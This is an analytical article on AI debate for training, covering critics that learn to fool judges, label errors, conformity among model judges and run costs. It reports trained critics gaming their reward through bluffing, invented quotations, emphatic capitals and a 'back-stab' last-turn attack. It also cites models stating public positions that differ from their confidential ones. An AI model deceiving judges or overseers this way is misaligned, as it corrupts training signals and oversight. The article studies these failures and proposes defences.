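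| Same | Misses many errors | No better than the judge | Any | Single judge, after improving its prompt or replacing the model |
| Same | Nearly as good as the critic | Slightly better than the judge | Small | Single judge |
| The judge can't read all the evidence | Can compare quoted passages | Can read and quote the evidence | Two statements per question | Judge's verdict after a statement for each side |
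| Taste or style | Agrees well with human ratings | Finds few faults that people care about | Small | Single judge with a tuned prompt |
| Taste or style | Accepts too much poor work | Finds faults that people also notice | Enough for thousands of debates before training | Reward model trained on preference pairs from debates |

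## Keeping the critic from fooling the judge

Where objections can be checked, the best-supported signal is a judge's verdict after a trained critic has given its objections. But training also teaches the critic to hack its own reward. Because that reward is the share of the judge's votes that go against the generator, an invented objection that wins a vote is rewarded as much as a sound one.

This does the most harm when the answer is right. Suppose the policy writes four critiques of a right answer. Three contain no serious objection, and for each of them the judge accepts the answer in all eight verdicts. In the fourth, the policy writes in capital letters that the proof is incomplete, and the judge rejects the answer in two of the eight verdicts. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, which gives the fourth critique an advantage of +1.73 in the GRPO-style calculation. In the earlier example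 of four critiques of a wrong solution, the critique that persuaded the judge to reject the solution in every verdict got +1.63. Training can therefore reinforce a small success at misleading the judge as strongly as the discovery of a real error.

The problem grows as the generator improves. Once 90% of answers are correct, 90% of the critic's training is on answers where it can earn reward only by misleading the judge. The same generic criticism also works on every question, whereas the critic has to find each real error separately.

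The critic also benefits from speaking after the generator. Kenton and colleagues point out in their blog post that the critic can adapt its attack to the answer, while the generator has to write an answer that will withstand whatever attack comes. If the debate ends with the critique, only the judge can catch a false claim in it.

### The Propose-Critique-Decide study

A 2026 study from the research programme MATS followed this process through training. In its format, called Propose-Critique-Decide, a generator solves a problem, a critic comments on the solution and a judge decides whether the solution is valid. Nobody assigns the generator an answer to defend. In the longer of two versions, the generator replies to the critique and the critic then speaks again, so in both versions the critic speaks last before the judge decides.

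The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH. One set of runs used a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge, and another used the debaters' own model. Each training step covered 64 problems with eight debates on each. The MATS team compared generators only with generators and critics only with critics, but the eight critiques in a group addressed eight different solutions, whereas DeepMind compares several critiques of the same solution. A critic in the MATS runs could therefore score above average just because its opponent had written a poor solution, which makes it harder for the critic to learn which objections work.

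The team compared both debates with RLVR, which it expected to do best, and with consultancy (a one-sided defence with no critic), which it expected to do worst. With the weak judge, accuracy on held-out problems rose in all four runs, and both debates stayed between consultancy and RLVR, as expected. With the stronger judge, the four curves were hard to tell apart. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

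Meanwhile, in the longer debate with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more right answers. The Qwen judge's verdicts also got worse, but later and by less.

This happened because, as the transcripts show, the critic had learned to condemn every solution, repeatedly calling it incomplete or below the standard of a proof, whether or not it contained an error. In the longer debate, the critic first told the judge that the solution appeared correct, then denounced it in the final turn. The team calls this the "back-stab" strategy. It suits the format because the opening agreement gives the generator nothing to rebut, and the attack comes when the generator can no longer reply.

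The team does not claim that the accuracy results show one method beating another. Each curve comes from a single random seed. The researchers had hoped for a positive result and had refined the debate prompts more than the consultancy prompts, so some of debate's lead may come from better prompts. They also had no run with a frozen critic, and they told the debaters to seek the truth in every run. The critic's behaviour is firmer evidence than the accuracy curves because it is visible in the transcripts and appeared with both judges, despite that instruction.

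Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model had nearly mastered these problems before training. They suspect this is why the MATS team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which artificially weakened it. If most solutions were right from the start, the critic had few real errors to train on, which may partly explain why it turned to empty condemnation so quickly.

### DeepMind's critic and its word limit

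DeepMind's critic did the same until the researchers restricted it. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training with current models probably produces a critic that fools the judge by default.

In the main runs, the prompt set a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. Its private reasoning had no such limit. Accuracy was similar at all three lengths. The experiments tested nothing between 150 words and no limit, so the length at which problems begin is unknown. The MATS study allowed messages of up to 768 tokens, or roughly 500 words of ordinary English, which is more than three times DeepMind's highest limit. This may be another reason why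 the critic fooled the judge in one study and not in the other.

The word limit restored the balance between the players but did not make the critic honest. Against the standard judge, the critic learned to point out steps the generator had really skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. These quibbles won a few votes but rarely a majority. When allowed 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, although the generator's accuracy held steady.

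The critic mostly bluffed against the handicapped judge, which could not reason before answering. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question, and wrote its claims in capital letters. Its valid objections were almost always about copying mistakes.

In one printed exchange, the critic tries to bluff the standard judge and fails. The problem asks which values of $x$ make $\log_2 x$, $1+\log_4 x$ and $\log_8 4x$ a geometric sequence. With $y=\log_2 x$, the terms become $y$, $1+y/2$ and $(2+y)/3$. The square of the middle term must equal the product of the other two, which gives $y^2-4y-12=0$, so $x$ is 64 or ¼. The generator found both values and separately ruled out $x=1$, where the first term is zero. The critic called this extra check a contradiction and "the single, outcome-changing error". The judge redid the algebra at length and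 accepted the answer.

The critic had missed the only debatable point. For $x=¼$ the terms are −2, 0 and 0, and some definitions of a geometric sequence don't allow zeros. A critique meant to inform the judge would have included that.

The word limit also cuts short the objections that a judge needs. In the problem about the smallest product, the critic had only 100 words and gave its objection without a derivation, so the judge had to work through pages of algebra to confirm it. A judge that couldn't do this algebra would struggle to tell a correct objection from a bluff. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may keep the critic from explaining subtle errors, which the judge may then miss.

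### How answers can improve while verdicts get worse

It seems odd that the MATS generator kept improving while the judge rejected more and more of its right answers. It is possible because the algorithm compares each answer with other answers to the same question. If the critic's rhetoric lowers every reward $r_i$ by the same amount $c$, it also lowers the group's average $\bar r$ by $c$, and the difference stays the same:

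$$(r_i - c) - (\bar r - c) = r_i - \bar r$$

The following invented group has two right and two wrong answers. Each cell gives the reward, with its difference from the group's average in brackets.

| Answer | Honest critic | All rewards fall by 0.3 | All fall by 0.6, but not below 0 | Only right answers lose 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 (+0.300) | 0.6 (+0.300) | 0.3 (+0.175) | 0.4 (+0.050) |
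| Right | 0.8 (+0.200) | 0.5 (+0.200) | 0.2 (+0.075) | 0.3 (−0.050) |
| Wrong | 0.4 (−0.200) | 0.1 (−0.200) | 0.0 (−0.125) | 0.4 (+0.050) |
| Wrong | 0.3 (−0.300) | 0.0 (−0.300) | 0.0 (−0.125) | 0.3 (−0.050) |

Lowering every answer's reward by 0.3 changes nothing for the generator. Because rewards can't fall below zero, lowering them by 0.6 leaves the wrong answers at zero and halves the right answers' average lead from 0.5 to 0.25. If the critic wins every vote on every answer, all the rewards are zero and the generator learns nothing.

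GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales small differences in reward back up but also amplifies the noise in them. Many groups stop being useful even before the rewards reach zero, because all their answers get the same reward and there is no difference to learn from. If the judge votes once on each of eight answers and has a 5 per cent chance of accepting each, it will reject all eight about 66 per cent of the time.

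The last column is worse. The critic's rhetoric works only against right answers, perhaps because the judge already doubted the wrong ones, with good reason. Right answers no longer score higher than wrong ones, and if their scores fell a little further, training would start to favour the wrong ones.

The MATS team tracked its judge by the share of correct verdicts, which can exaggerate the damage a critic does. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, giving 84 correct verdicts. If the critic lowers both rates by 40 points, the judge accepts half of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, giving only 60 correct verdicts. But a right answer is still 50 points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so the reward is about as useful as before. Judge MCC, DeepMind's measure, falls only from 0.50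 to 0.41. The reward in the MATS work may therefore still have favoured right answers despite the judge's steep decline, and the rising accuracy suggests that it did.

DeepMind's runs without a word limit probably went past this point. When a critic wins on almost every problem, right and wrong answers earn nearly the same reward, which would explain why accuracy collapsed in those runs.

### Whether the critic's dishonesty matters

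Kenton and colleagues discard the critic after training and tolerate its lies. In their blog post, they even see some merit in the critic's advantage, because an answer must be overwhelmingly convincing to survive its criticism. The MATS team grants that one could accept a debate that doesn't encourage honesty in the later turns if only the answer's quality matters.

The MATS team nevertheless thinks the critic's behaviour may be its most important observation. It blames the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection, never reward it for honesty, and give it the last word. Using other models or tasks would not change these rules. The DeepMind researchers are also uneasy. They had hoped for a critic that searches aggressively for real flaws, but theirs also demanded, in capital letters, that the judge find a catastrophic error.

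A deceptive critic need not spoil the generator's training, but only if the deception lowers the reward for right and wrong answers by roughly the same amount. A developer with an answer key can tell when this stops being true. Debate is meant for developers without one, who would see only the generator's reward falling, which could equally mean that the critic had become better at finding errors.

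Leaving out the critic's turn at deployment does not undo the critic's training. DeepMind trains a single set of weights in both roles, so the model that users get has also practised inventing quotations. Kenton and colleagues themselves worry that a coding agent rewarded for tampering with its tests could become more willing to get round its instructions in general. Rewarding a critic for deceit might have a similar effect. One could test for this by training a second generator whose critic has separate weights, then comparing how honest the two generators are on unrelated tasks. Until someone runs this test, we can't assume that deploying only the first answer avoids the problem.

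### Possible remedies

Of the proposed remedies, word limits have the best evidence from training. Irving and colleagues already specified short statements up to a limit in 2018. The other proposals try to change what the critic gains from misleading the judge, or to make the judge harder to mislead.

**Penalties for spurious critiques.** The MATS team suggests penalizing the critic heavily whenever the generator can show that a critique is spurious, but it has not reported testing this. The generator would gain by calling every critique spurious, so somebody has to rule on the accusation, and the obvious candidate is the judge that the critic is already fooling. A narrower penalty would be easier to enforce. A program can check whether words the critic puts in quotation marks appear in the answer, and cancel the critic's reward if they don't. In the design for medical advice, where every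 objection must quote the answer, this would rule out invented quotations but not misleading comments on real ones.

The team also suggests having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. This would keep the critic from tailoring its last attack to the generator's final statement, but the critic could still save a new accusation for the end, when the generator can't answer it. Debaters presented their arguments simultaneously in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), but that study did not train them by reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the format restrains a critic that has learned to exploit its position.

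A related proposal by a former competitive debater, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, recommends modeling the protocols on American policy debate. Policy debate separates speeches that build a case from later rebuttals, where convention forbids new arguments, and the side that opens the debate also closes it. The post describes the critic as withholding its most valuable critique until the final turn. That description somewhat overrates the MATS critic, whose final turns were often just denunciations. A ban on new arguments in rebuttals would stop a critic from agreeing first and attacking later, but it would not stop one that was harsh from the start.

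Giving the generator the last word is the version with some evidence from training. DeepMind's three-turn debate, which ends with the generator's reply, kept the handicapped judge's verdicts more stable than the two-turn debate did. In the MATS study's four-turn debate, the critic spoke last and the judge deteriorated sharply. The two studies also differ in models, problems and word limits, so the comparison is only suggestive. Adding a fourth turn to DeepMind's debate and changing nothing else would settle whether the last word made the difference. Rebuttals had mixed results in Arcadia Alignment's simulated training, which also suggests that a final reply is not a safe default for every task.

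A stronger judge slowed the decline in the MATS study but did not prevent it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beats a one-sided defence only when the judge is above some threshold of ability. A judge that is too weak is easily fooled, and one strong enough to judge the answers almost perfectly has little use for a critic, so the useful range may be narrow on any given task. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a fixed judge of any intelligence will have errors that a model can find with enough training.

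The judge could also be trained. Anthropic (2023) described debates in which the judge learns from questions with known answers while the population of debaters stays fixed. Such a judge could learn to ignore words in all capitals and unsupported accusations. But a critic in training keeps changing, so the judge would need new examples as the critic develops new tricks. On tasks without known answers, the judge would have to apply what it learned from other tasks.

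A comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* points out that a critic has no reason to concede unless it is rewarded for doing so. Suppose a concession ends the debate in a draw worth 0.5 to each side. If an attack wins 20 per cent of the votes against a right answer and 70 per cent against a wrong one, the critic does best by conceding when the answer is right and attacking when it is wrong, as it should. But if its attacks come to win 60 per cent of the votes against right answers, attacking always scores higher and the critic stops conceding. A draw therefore works only while the judge can usually resist bad arguments. This may be why DeepMind's preliminary debates with draws did no better than the single judge, though Kenton and colleagues don't give a reason.

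A more radical change is to let the critic choose its side, as Elasky and colleagues did when they measured judges without training any models. In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a reader objected that this is a grader with some scaffolding, not an adversarial debate, and the respondent conceded that it isn't adversarial. The objection matters more for training than for labelling. A prompted critic can endorse a right answer because no reward is at stake, but a critic in training needs a reward, and rewarding it for choosing the correct side requires knowing which side is correct. DeepMind used an answer key to train a critic to lead the judge to the right verdict, and even then the critic learned slowly.

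## Detecting conformity and shared bias in debate labels

Debate labels can be wrong even if no critic has learned to mislead the judge. Debaters sometimes drop a correct answer because the others disagree, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The harm to the trained model depends on how many labels are wrong, but more on whether the errors follow a pattern.

### How label errors reach the reward model

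Training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two scores, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. This makes the effect of random errors easy to calculate. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels on some kind of pair is wrong, and the reward model puts the better response ahead by a gap $g$. The average loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g),$$

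which is lowest when $\sigma(g) = 1-\varepsilon$, or

$$g = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With clean labels, the gap between the better and worse responses grows without limit as training continues. If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, the gap settles at $\ln 4$, about 1.39. At 40 per cent it settles at about 0.41, with the better response still ahead. The order reverses only if more than half of the labels are wrong.

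Experiments broadly support this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels at random and found that reward models stayed as accurate up to a point but became less confident. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6 per cent of 300,000 labels were wrong, and learning followed the same trend as with clean labels, though the theory predicts that learning from noisy labels takes more comparisons. Real labellers probably make most of their mistakes on close calls. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates this by making errors more likely when two responses have similar scores. No pair in the simulation has an error rate above 50 per cent, so the order of the responses is preserved.

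Systematic errors, by contrast, can teach the reward model to prefer wrong answers. Suppose 250 of 1,000 pairs set a short correct answer against a long wrong one, and a judge that prefers long answers mislabels 200 of those 250 but gets the other 750 right. The overall error rate is still 20 per cent, but it is 80 per cent among the 250 pairs, where the reward gap between the correct and wrong answers settles at $\ln(0.2/0.8)$, or −1.39. The reward model can tell these pairs apart by length, so it learns to score the long wrong answer higher, and the policy learns to write such answers. Ten times as many pairs would only make the estimate of −1.39 more precise.

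Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, try to repair wrong labels during training. Their version of DPO gives every pair a weight between 1 (keep the label) and 0 (reverse it), and lowers the weight when the model's confident prediction contradicts the label. The trained model's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30 per cent.

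Such a method cannot recover every label, however. If a label has an even chance of being flipped and the true gap is $d$, even the best possible test misjudges it with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 20 per cent for a gap of 1.39. The method also starts from an ordinary DPO model, and the guarantees that Luo and colleagues prove hold only if this model's preferences broadly agree with the true ones. If the model has already learned to prefer long answers, the method may flip correct labels.

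### Copies of one model as judges

A majority vote reduces errors only if the judges make different ones. Three independent judges that are each right 70 per cent of the time reach a correct majority with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

Three identical judges always agree, so their majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as one judge.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, then $n$ judges carry about as much evidence as

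$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight judges on 1,133 preference pairs, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 4.9. If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, a unanimous vote of ten independent judges would imply odds of nearly 4,800 to 1 that the label is correct. With 3.5 judges' worth of evidence, the odds are about 20 to 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise found almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth.

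Copies of one model make a worse panel than different models because their errors are more correlated. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. Three judges as similar as the two Qwens would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges. Changing the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors. A persona is also a change of prompt, so three personas played by one model shouldn't count as three independent judges until someone has measured their errors.

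### Debaters that give up correct answers

Debaters also read one another's answers, so one debater's mistake can spread to the others. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in groups of three, with two rounds of debate and 100 questions per test, repeated with five random seeds. The table compares majority-vote accuracy before and after debate for some of the groups.

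| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

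In the study, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA and in seven on MMLU, but raised it in six on GSM8K. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, though the largest losses are not. More debaters switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. A debater was most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else in the group shared it. Telling the debaters to maximise a payoff for correct answers did not help, and in many cases they abandoned right answers more often.

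These switches need not all come from peer pressure, because models also change their answers when asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this with five copies of GPT-4o on 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which the copies had first disagreed. Each copy reconsidered its answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their reasoning as well. Of the 5,200 answers, 37 per cent changed when the copy reconsidered alone. Each row of the table leaves out copies that had already changed their answer under the conditions above it, and the last two rows count only switches to another copy's answer.

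| What the copy saw | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | One wrong answer to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| The others' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Conformity is real but not always harmful, since copies that followed the others changed slightly more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. They were swayed mostly by how many peers gave an answer. In a controlled test with four peers, GPT-4o was right 14.0 per cent of the time when one peer had the right answer, 61.2 per cent when two did and 89.2 per cent when three did.

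For a label set, the group's final vote matters most. Over all 4,900 questions in the sample, the vote was right 76.2 per cent of the time before the debate and 77.4 per cent after it. It was also right 77.4 per cent of the time when the copies reconsidered alone, which took far less text. Reconsidering alone changed 12 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74 per cent of Qwen3-Plus's, so a developer has to measure the rate for the model in use.

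### Agreement in public and in private

A debater that joins the majority may not have accepted its reasons. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of four models on questions that require an intermediate fact. Debaters that had given in to a wrong majority still represented the fact behind their original answer. When Qwen3.5-4B could not see its own earlier answer, it gave in 89 per cent of the time instead of 8 per cent. This is a reason to keep each debater's first answer in its prompt, which is easy to do.

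Personas can add to the pressure to conform if they imply a hierarchy. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model spent five rounds discussing a decision, such as whether to promote an employee or submit a manuscript. At each turn, a debater gave one statement that its partner would read and one that the prompt described as confidential. No prompt included an instruction to agree.

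Across ten models, the studied debater's public and confidential positions differed in 2.8 per cent of turns on average. This rose to 39.9 per cent when the researchers added a reason to stay on good terms with the partner, such as a past favour or a future grant. With such a reason, the rate was about 9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and above 90 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One debater wrote confidentially that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still found the evidence for the promotion insufficient.

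The confidential statement is another output, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat it as the model's true belief. But it shows that a reward built from public statements can depend on the relationship between the personas. In a debate about medical advice, a junior doctor who needs a reference from the consultant would be a poor choice of persona. If such a relationship is unavoidable, the debaters can give their final answers without seeing one another's.

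### Training debaters to resist pressure

Song, Pala and colleagues tried to train this weakness away. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, put five Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 14 billion parameters through a simulated quiz in which scripted peers supported or opposed each model's answer. They define resistance $R$ as the share of right answers that a model keeps, and utility $U$ as the share of wrong answers that it corrects. If a share $p$ of its answers is right at first, its accuracy changes by

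$$\Delta = (1-p)\,U - p\,(1-R).$$

A model that starts a debate at 70 per cent accuracy, keeps 85 per cent of its right answers and corrects 25 per cent of its wrong ones loses 3 points. To break even, it would have to correct wrong answers at 2.3 times the rate at which it abandons right ones. At 90 per cent accuracy the ratio is 9, so debate can more easily lower the accuracy of a model that starts out more accurate.

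The models were also easier to mislead if a peer had agreed with them before. When peers backed the most plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B kept 54.0 per cent of its right answers if those peers had always agreed with it in earlier rounds, and 67.5 per cent if they had always disagreed. This is a problem for debates among copies of one model, which agree most of the time.

The most effective remedy trained models with GRPO on questions that included the peers' answers and their record from earlier rounds, and rewarded only a correct final answer. Averaged over the models, it reached 65.6 per cent accuracy without peers and 60.7 per cent with them. With peers, imitating correct answers reached only 44.2 per cent, and a prompt encouraging the model to trust its own judgement reached 52.4 per cent.

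Most of this gain seems to come from the models answering better in general. Faced with the plausible wrong answer, the trained Qwen2.5-14B kept 57.7 per cent of its right answers, up from 54.0. The paper contradicts itself on whether the models became more robust. Its abstract and conclusion report that training made accuracy more sensitive to peers, while the results section describes the sensitivity as similar to that of the untrained models. The method needs known answers, so a developer would have to train the debaters on questions that have them and hope the skill carries over to the questions that need labels.

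### Biases that debate amplifies in a judge

A judge can also conform to a critic. In *Judging with Many Minds*, a judge model compared two responses, a second model criticised its verdict, and the judge could then revise it. To measure bias, the researchers changed something that should not affect the verdict and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the order of the responses (position), padded one of them (length), added a claim that most people preferred one (bandwagon), or told the judge to reason before assessing the responses (reasoning).

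The table gives the share of DeepSeek-V3's verdicts that stayed unchanged on 480 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. A higher share is better. In the last column, DeepSeek-V3 acts as a final judge that reads four models' independent verdicts, including its own, and gives a new one.

| Bias | Judge alone | After one round | After three rounds | Panel with a final judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
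| Position | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.717 | 0.825 |
| Length | 0.746 | 0.687 | 0.704 | 0.765 |
| Bandwagon | 0.748 | 0.721 | 0.719 | 0.733 |
| Reasoning | 0.883 | 0.758 | 0.717 | 0.873 |

All four biases got worse after the first round in every pairing of judge and critic, and later rounds did not reverse this. Panels with a final judge were typically within 2 per cent of a single judge. Larger panels were sometimes less sensitive to position. With GPT-4o-mini as the final judge and four models on the panel, position consistency on a second dataset rose from 0.793 to 0.854.

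These figures probably overstate the bias. A debate contains more randomly generated text than a single verdict, and the prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, so some verdicts would change if the researchers ran the same debate twice. Subtracting the rate of change between two identical runs would give a cleaner measure of bias, but it still wouldn't show whether the verdicts are correct.

The study tested one correction, a critic modified with PINE, a method that changes the attention mechanism so that the order of the responses cannot affect the critic. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's position consistency was 0.817 after one round and 0.831 after three, compared with 0.667 and 0.648 when its critic was an unmodified copy of itself. Adding the PINE model to a panel made little difference, perhaps because the final judge did not give its verdicts more weight than the others.

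### Human and model judges

People may handle a debate differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but did not improve after a conversation with a single advocate. Confidence-weighted voting raised group accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

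Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 (a drop that could be chance), and the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping. The larger models had less room to improve because they already answered most questions correctly. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the laypeople. These results are a reason to check whether debate improves a particular model's labels, but not to replace that model with laypeople.

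Carro and colleagues also studied how judges influence one another. They formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave some of them a true belief about the topic and others a false one, and let them deliberate after the debate. Judges in the minority changed their verdict 25.1 per cent of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2 per cent. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their verdict 53.8 per cent of the time and majority judges 5.1 per cent, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

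Minority judges gave in more often when they were right (25.8 per cent) than when they were wrong (17.7 per cent). In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models and given different personas, the pattern reversed, with 11.1 per cent giving in when right and 27.8 per cent when wrong. Deliberation raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Because the panels varied both models and personas, it isn't clear which helped. For copies of one model, a secret vote is a safer way to produce a label than deliberation.

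### Tests for a label set

Most of these problems leave traces that a developer can look for before training. The first three tests below need no known answers.

| Test | How to run it | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order | Judge each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders | The judge favours a position |
| Swap the personas | Keep a statement's content and attach it to another persona | The judge scores the speaker, not the statement |
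| Compare rounds | Label each item after the first round and after the last | Few changes: later rounds are wasted. Many: check their direction |
| Count correct-to-wrong changes | Use items with known answers, with and without discussion | Debaters or judges are giving in to one another |

Position bias is the easiest bias to correct. Randomizing the order of the responses turns it into random error, which shrinks the gaps between the reward model's scores but preserves their ranking. The bias is harmful when the order follows a pattern, such as always putting the newer model's response first. Judging each pair in both orders and discarding pairs with conflicting verdicts removes most of the problem.

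The persona swap would have been useful for RLDF. If the 60-year-old's remarks about gardening had scored lower for bias when a 20-year-old made them, the judge would have been reacting to the age, and the reward model could have learned to do the same.

Comparing rounds shows how many labels the debate changed, but not whether it improved them. That takes a sample with known answers. Suppose 300 of 400 first-round labels are right. After the debate, 40 of these have become wrong and 20 of the wrong ones have become right, so accuracy has fallen from 75 to 70 per cent. McNemar's test, which Carro and colleagues use for their before-and-after comparisons, looks only at the 60 labels whose correctness changed. If the debate had no real effect, about half of them should have changed in each direction. The statistic is

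$$\frac{(40-20)^2}{40+20} \approx 6.7,$$

and a value this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred samples. The Negative Agreement Rate, a measure that Qian cites from *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), similarly tracks how often debaters abandon a correct position during a disagreement.

The same 400 items should also go through a control in which the debaters reconsider without seeing one another's answers. If 15 labels become wrong in the control and 18 become right, discussion probably caused the loss in the debate, and the first-round labels are better training data. If the control shows the same loss as the debate, the model's answers are unstable even without discussion, and averaging several independent answers would help more than changing the debate.

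The first three tests can miss a bias that every copy shares. The judge in the earlier example prefers the long wrong answer in either order, in every round and whichever persona wrote it. Padding a response would expose this bias, but only if someone suspects it. A more general check is to group the items with known answers by features such as length, topic and persona, and calculate the error rate for each group. If more than half of a group's labels are wrong, they will train the reward model to rank those responses in the wrong order. The groups can be fairly small. If 20 of 25 labels in a group are wrong, the 95 per cent interval for its error rate is about 61 to 91 per cent, which is high enough to justify removing the group or having people label it.

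## Budgeting the run and checking the result

Once a label set has passed these tests, a developer can estimate the cost of training on debates. The MATS team published an itemised estimate for the four-turn version of Propose-Critique-Decide, with 512 debates per training step. Each debate produces six texts, because the two debaters each reason in private before their first turn and then write four turns between them. If every text reaches the limit of 768 tokens, a step takes about 5 million input tokens, 2 million generated tokens and 4 million training tokens. The training count is higher than the generated count because training also processes the text that a debater has read. At $0.12, $0.30 and $0.36 per million tokens respectively, a step costs $2.64, which the team rounds to $2.50, or $250 for 100 steps.

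The estimate covers only the debaters, so the table below adds a judge that writes 768 tokens per verdict at the same prices. It uses the team's assumptions, without the rounding, for a two-turn debate and for a single-judge run with the same 512 solutions and no critic.

| Per training step | Single judge | Two-turn debate | Four-turn debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 0.6M | 2.0M | 4.9M |
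| Generated tokens | 0.8M | 1.6M | 2.4M |
| Trained tokens | 1.0M | 2.4M | 3.9M |
| Cost without the judge | $0.66 | $1.56 | $2.72 |
| Judge, one verdict per answer | $0.18 | $0.22 | $0.32 |
| Judge, eight verdicts per answer | $1.42 | $1.80 | $2.55 |
| **100 steps, one verdict** | **$84** | **$179** | **$304** |
| **100 steps, eight verdicts** | **$208** | **$336** | **$527** |

With one verdict per answer, a two-turn debate costs about twice as much as a single judge. With eight verdicts, as in the DeepMind study, it costs only 1.6 times as much, because judging then makes up most of the single-judge cost. Caching lowers the cost of judging, since the judge reads the same transcript eight times. Thinking Machines, whose training service the MATS team used, charges between a tenth and a fifth of the normal price for cached input (*Models & Pricing*). That would save more than a dollar on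 each step of the four-turn debate.

These prices are already out of date. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports that the price of training one small model rose by 10 per cent on 17 July 2026. Planning mistakes can matter much more. The MATS team's first estimates were about ten times too low because they left out the eight debates per problem. The team also warns that four configurations with three repeats each can cost $3,000 overnight, and that a larger model can multiply the bill by ten.

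The total compute for a debate run also depends on how many steps it needs. DeepMind's debate runs took longer to peak because they used a lower learning rate and spent half of each batch on the critic. If a quarter of the learning rate means four times as many steps, a two-turn debate needs roughly 8.5 times as much compute as a single judge to reach the same point. Kenton and colleagues add that using separate weights for the two roles would double the memory, and that debate makes the training code more complex.

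### Running fewer debates

The simplest way to reduce computation is to run the debates once and train a reward model on them. RLDF needed 5,000 debates, while 100 steps of the MATS design need 51,200. The reward model then scores each response in one pass, and several training runs can share it. However, the stored debates cover only old responses. If the policy learns a new trick, they will contain no objections to it, so the developer should periodically add debates about the policy's current responses.

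Another option is to call the critic only when the judge seems unsure. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) cites work by Eo and others that applies this approach to question answering. The study's own selection method found questions on which debate was safe, but not those on which it was useful. In training, a trick that wins all eight votes would look like a confident verdict and never reach the critic, so a random share of the confident cases should go to the critic as well.

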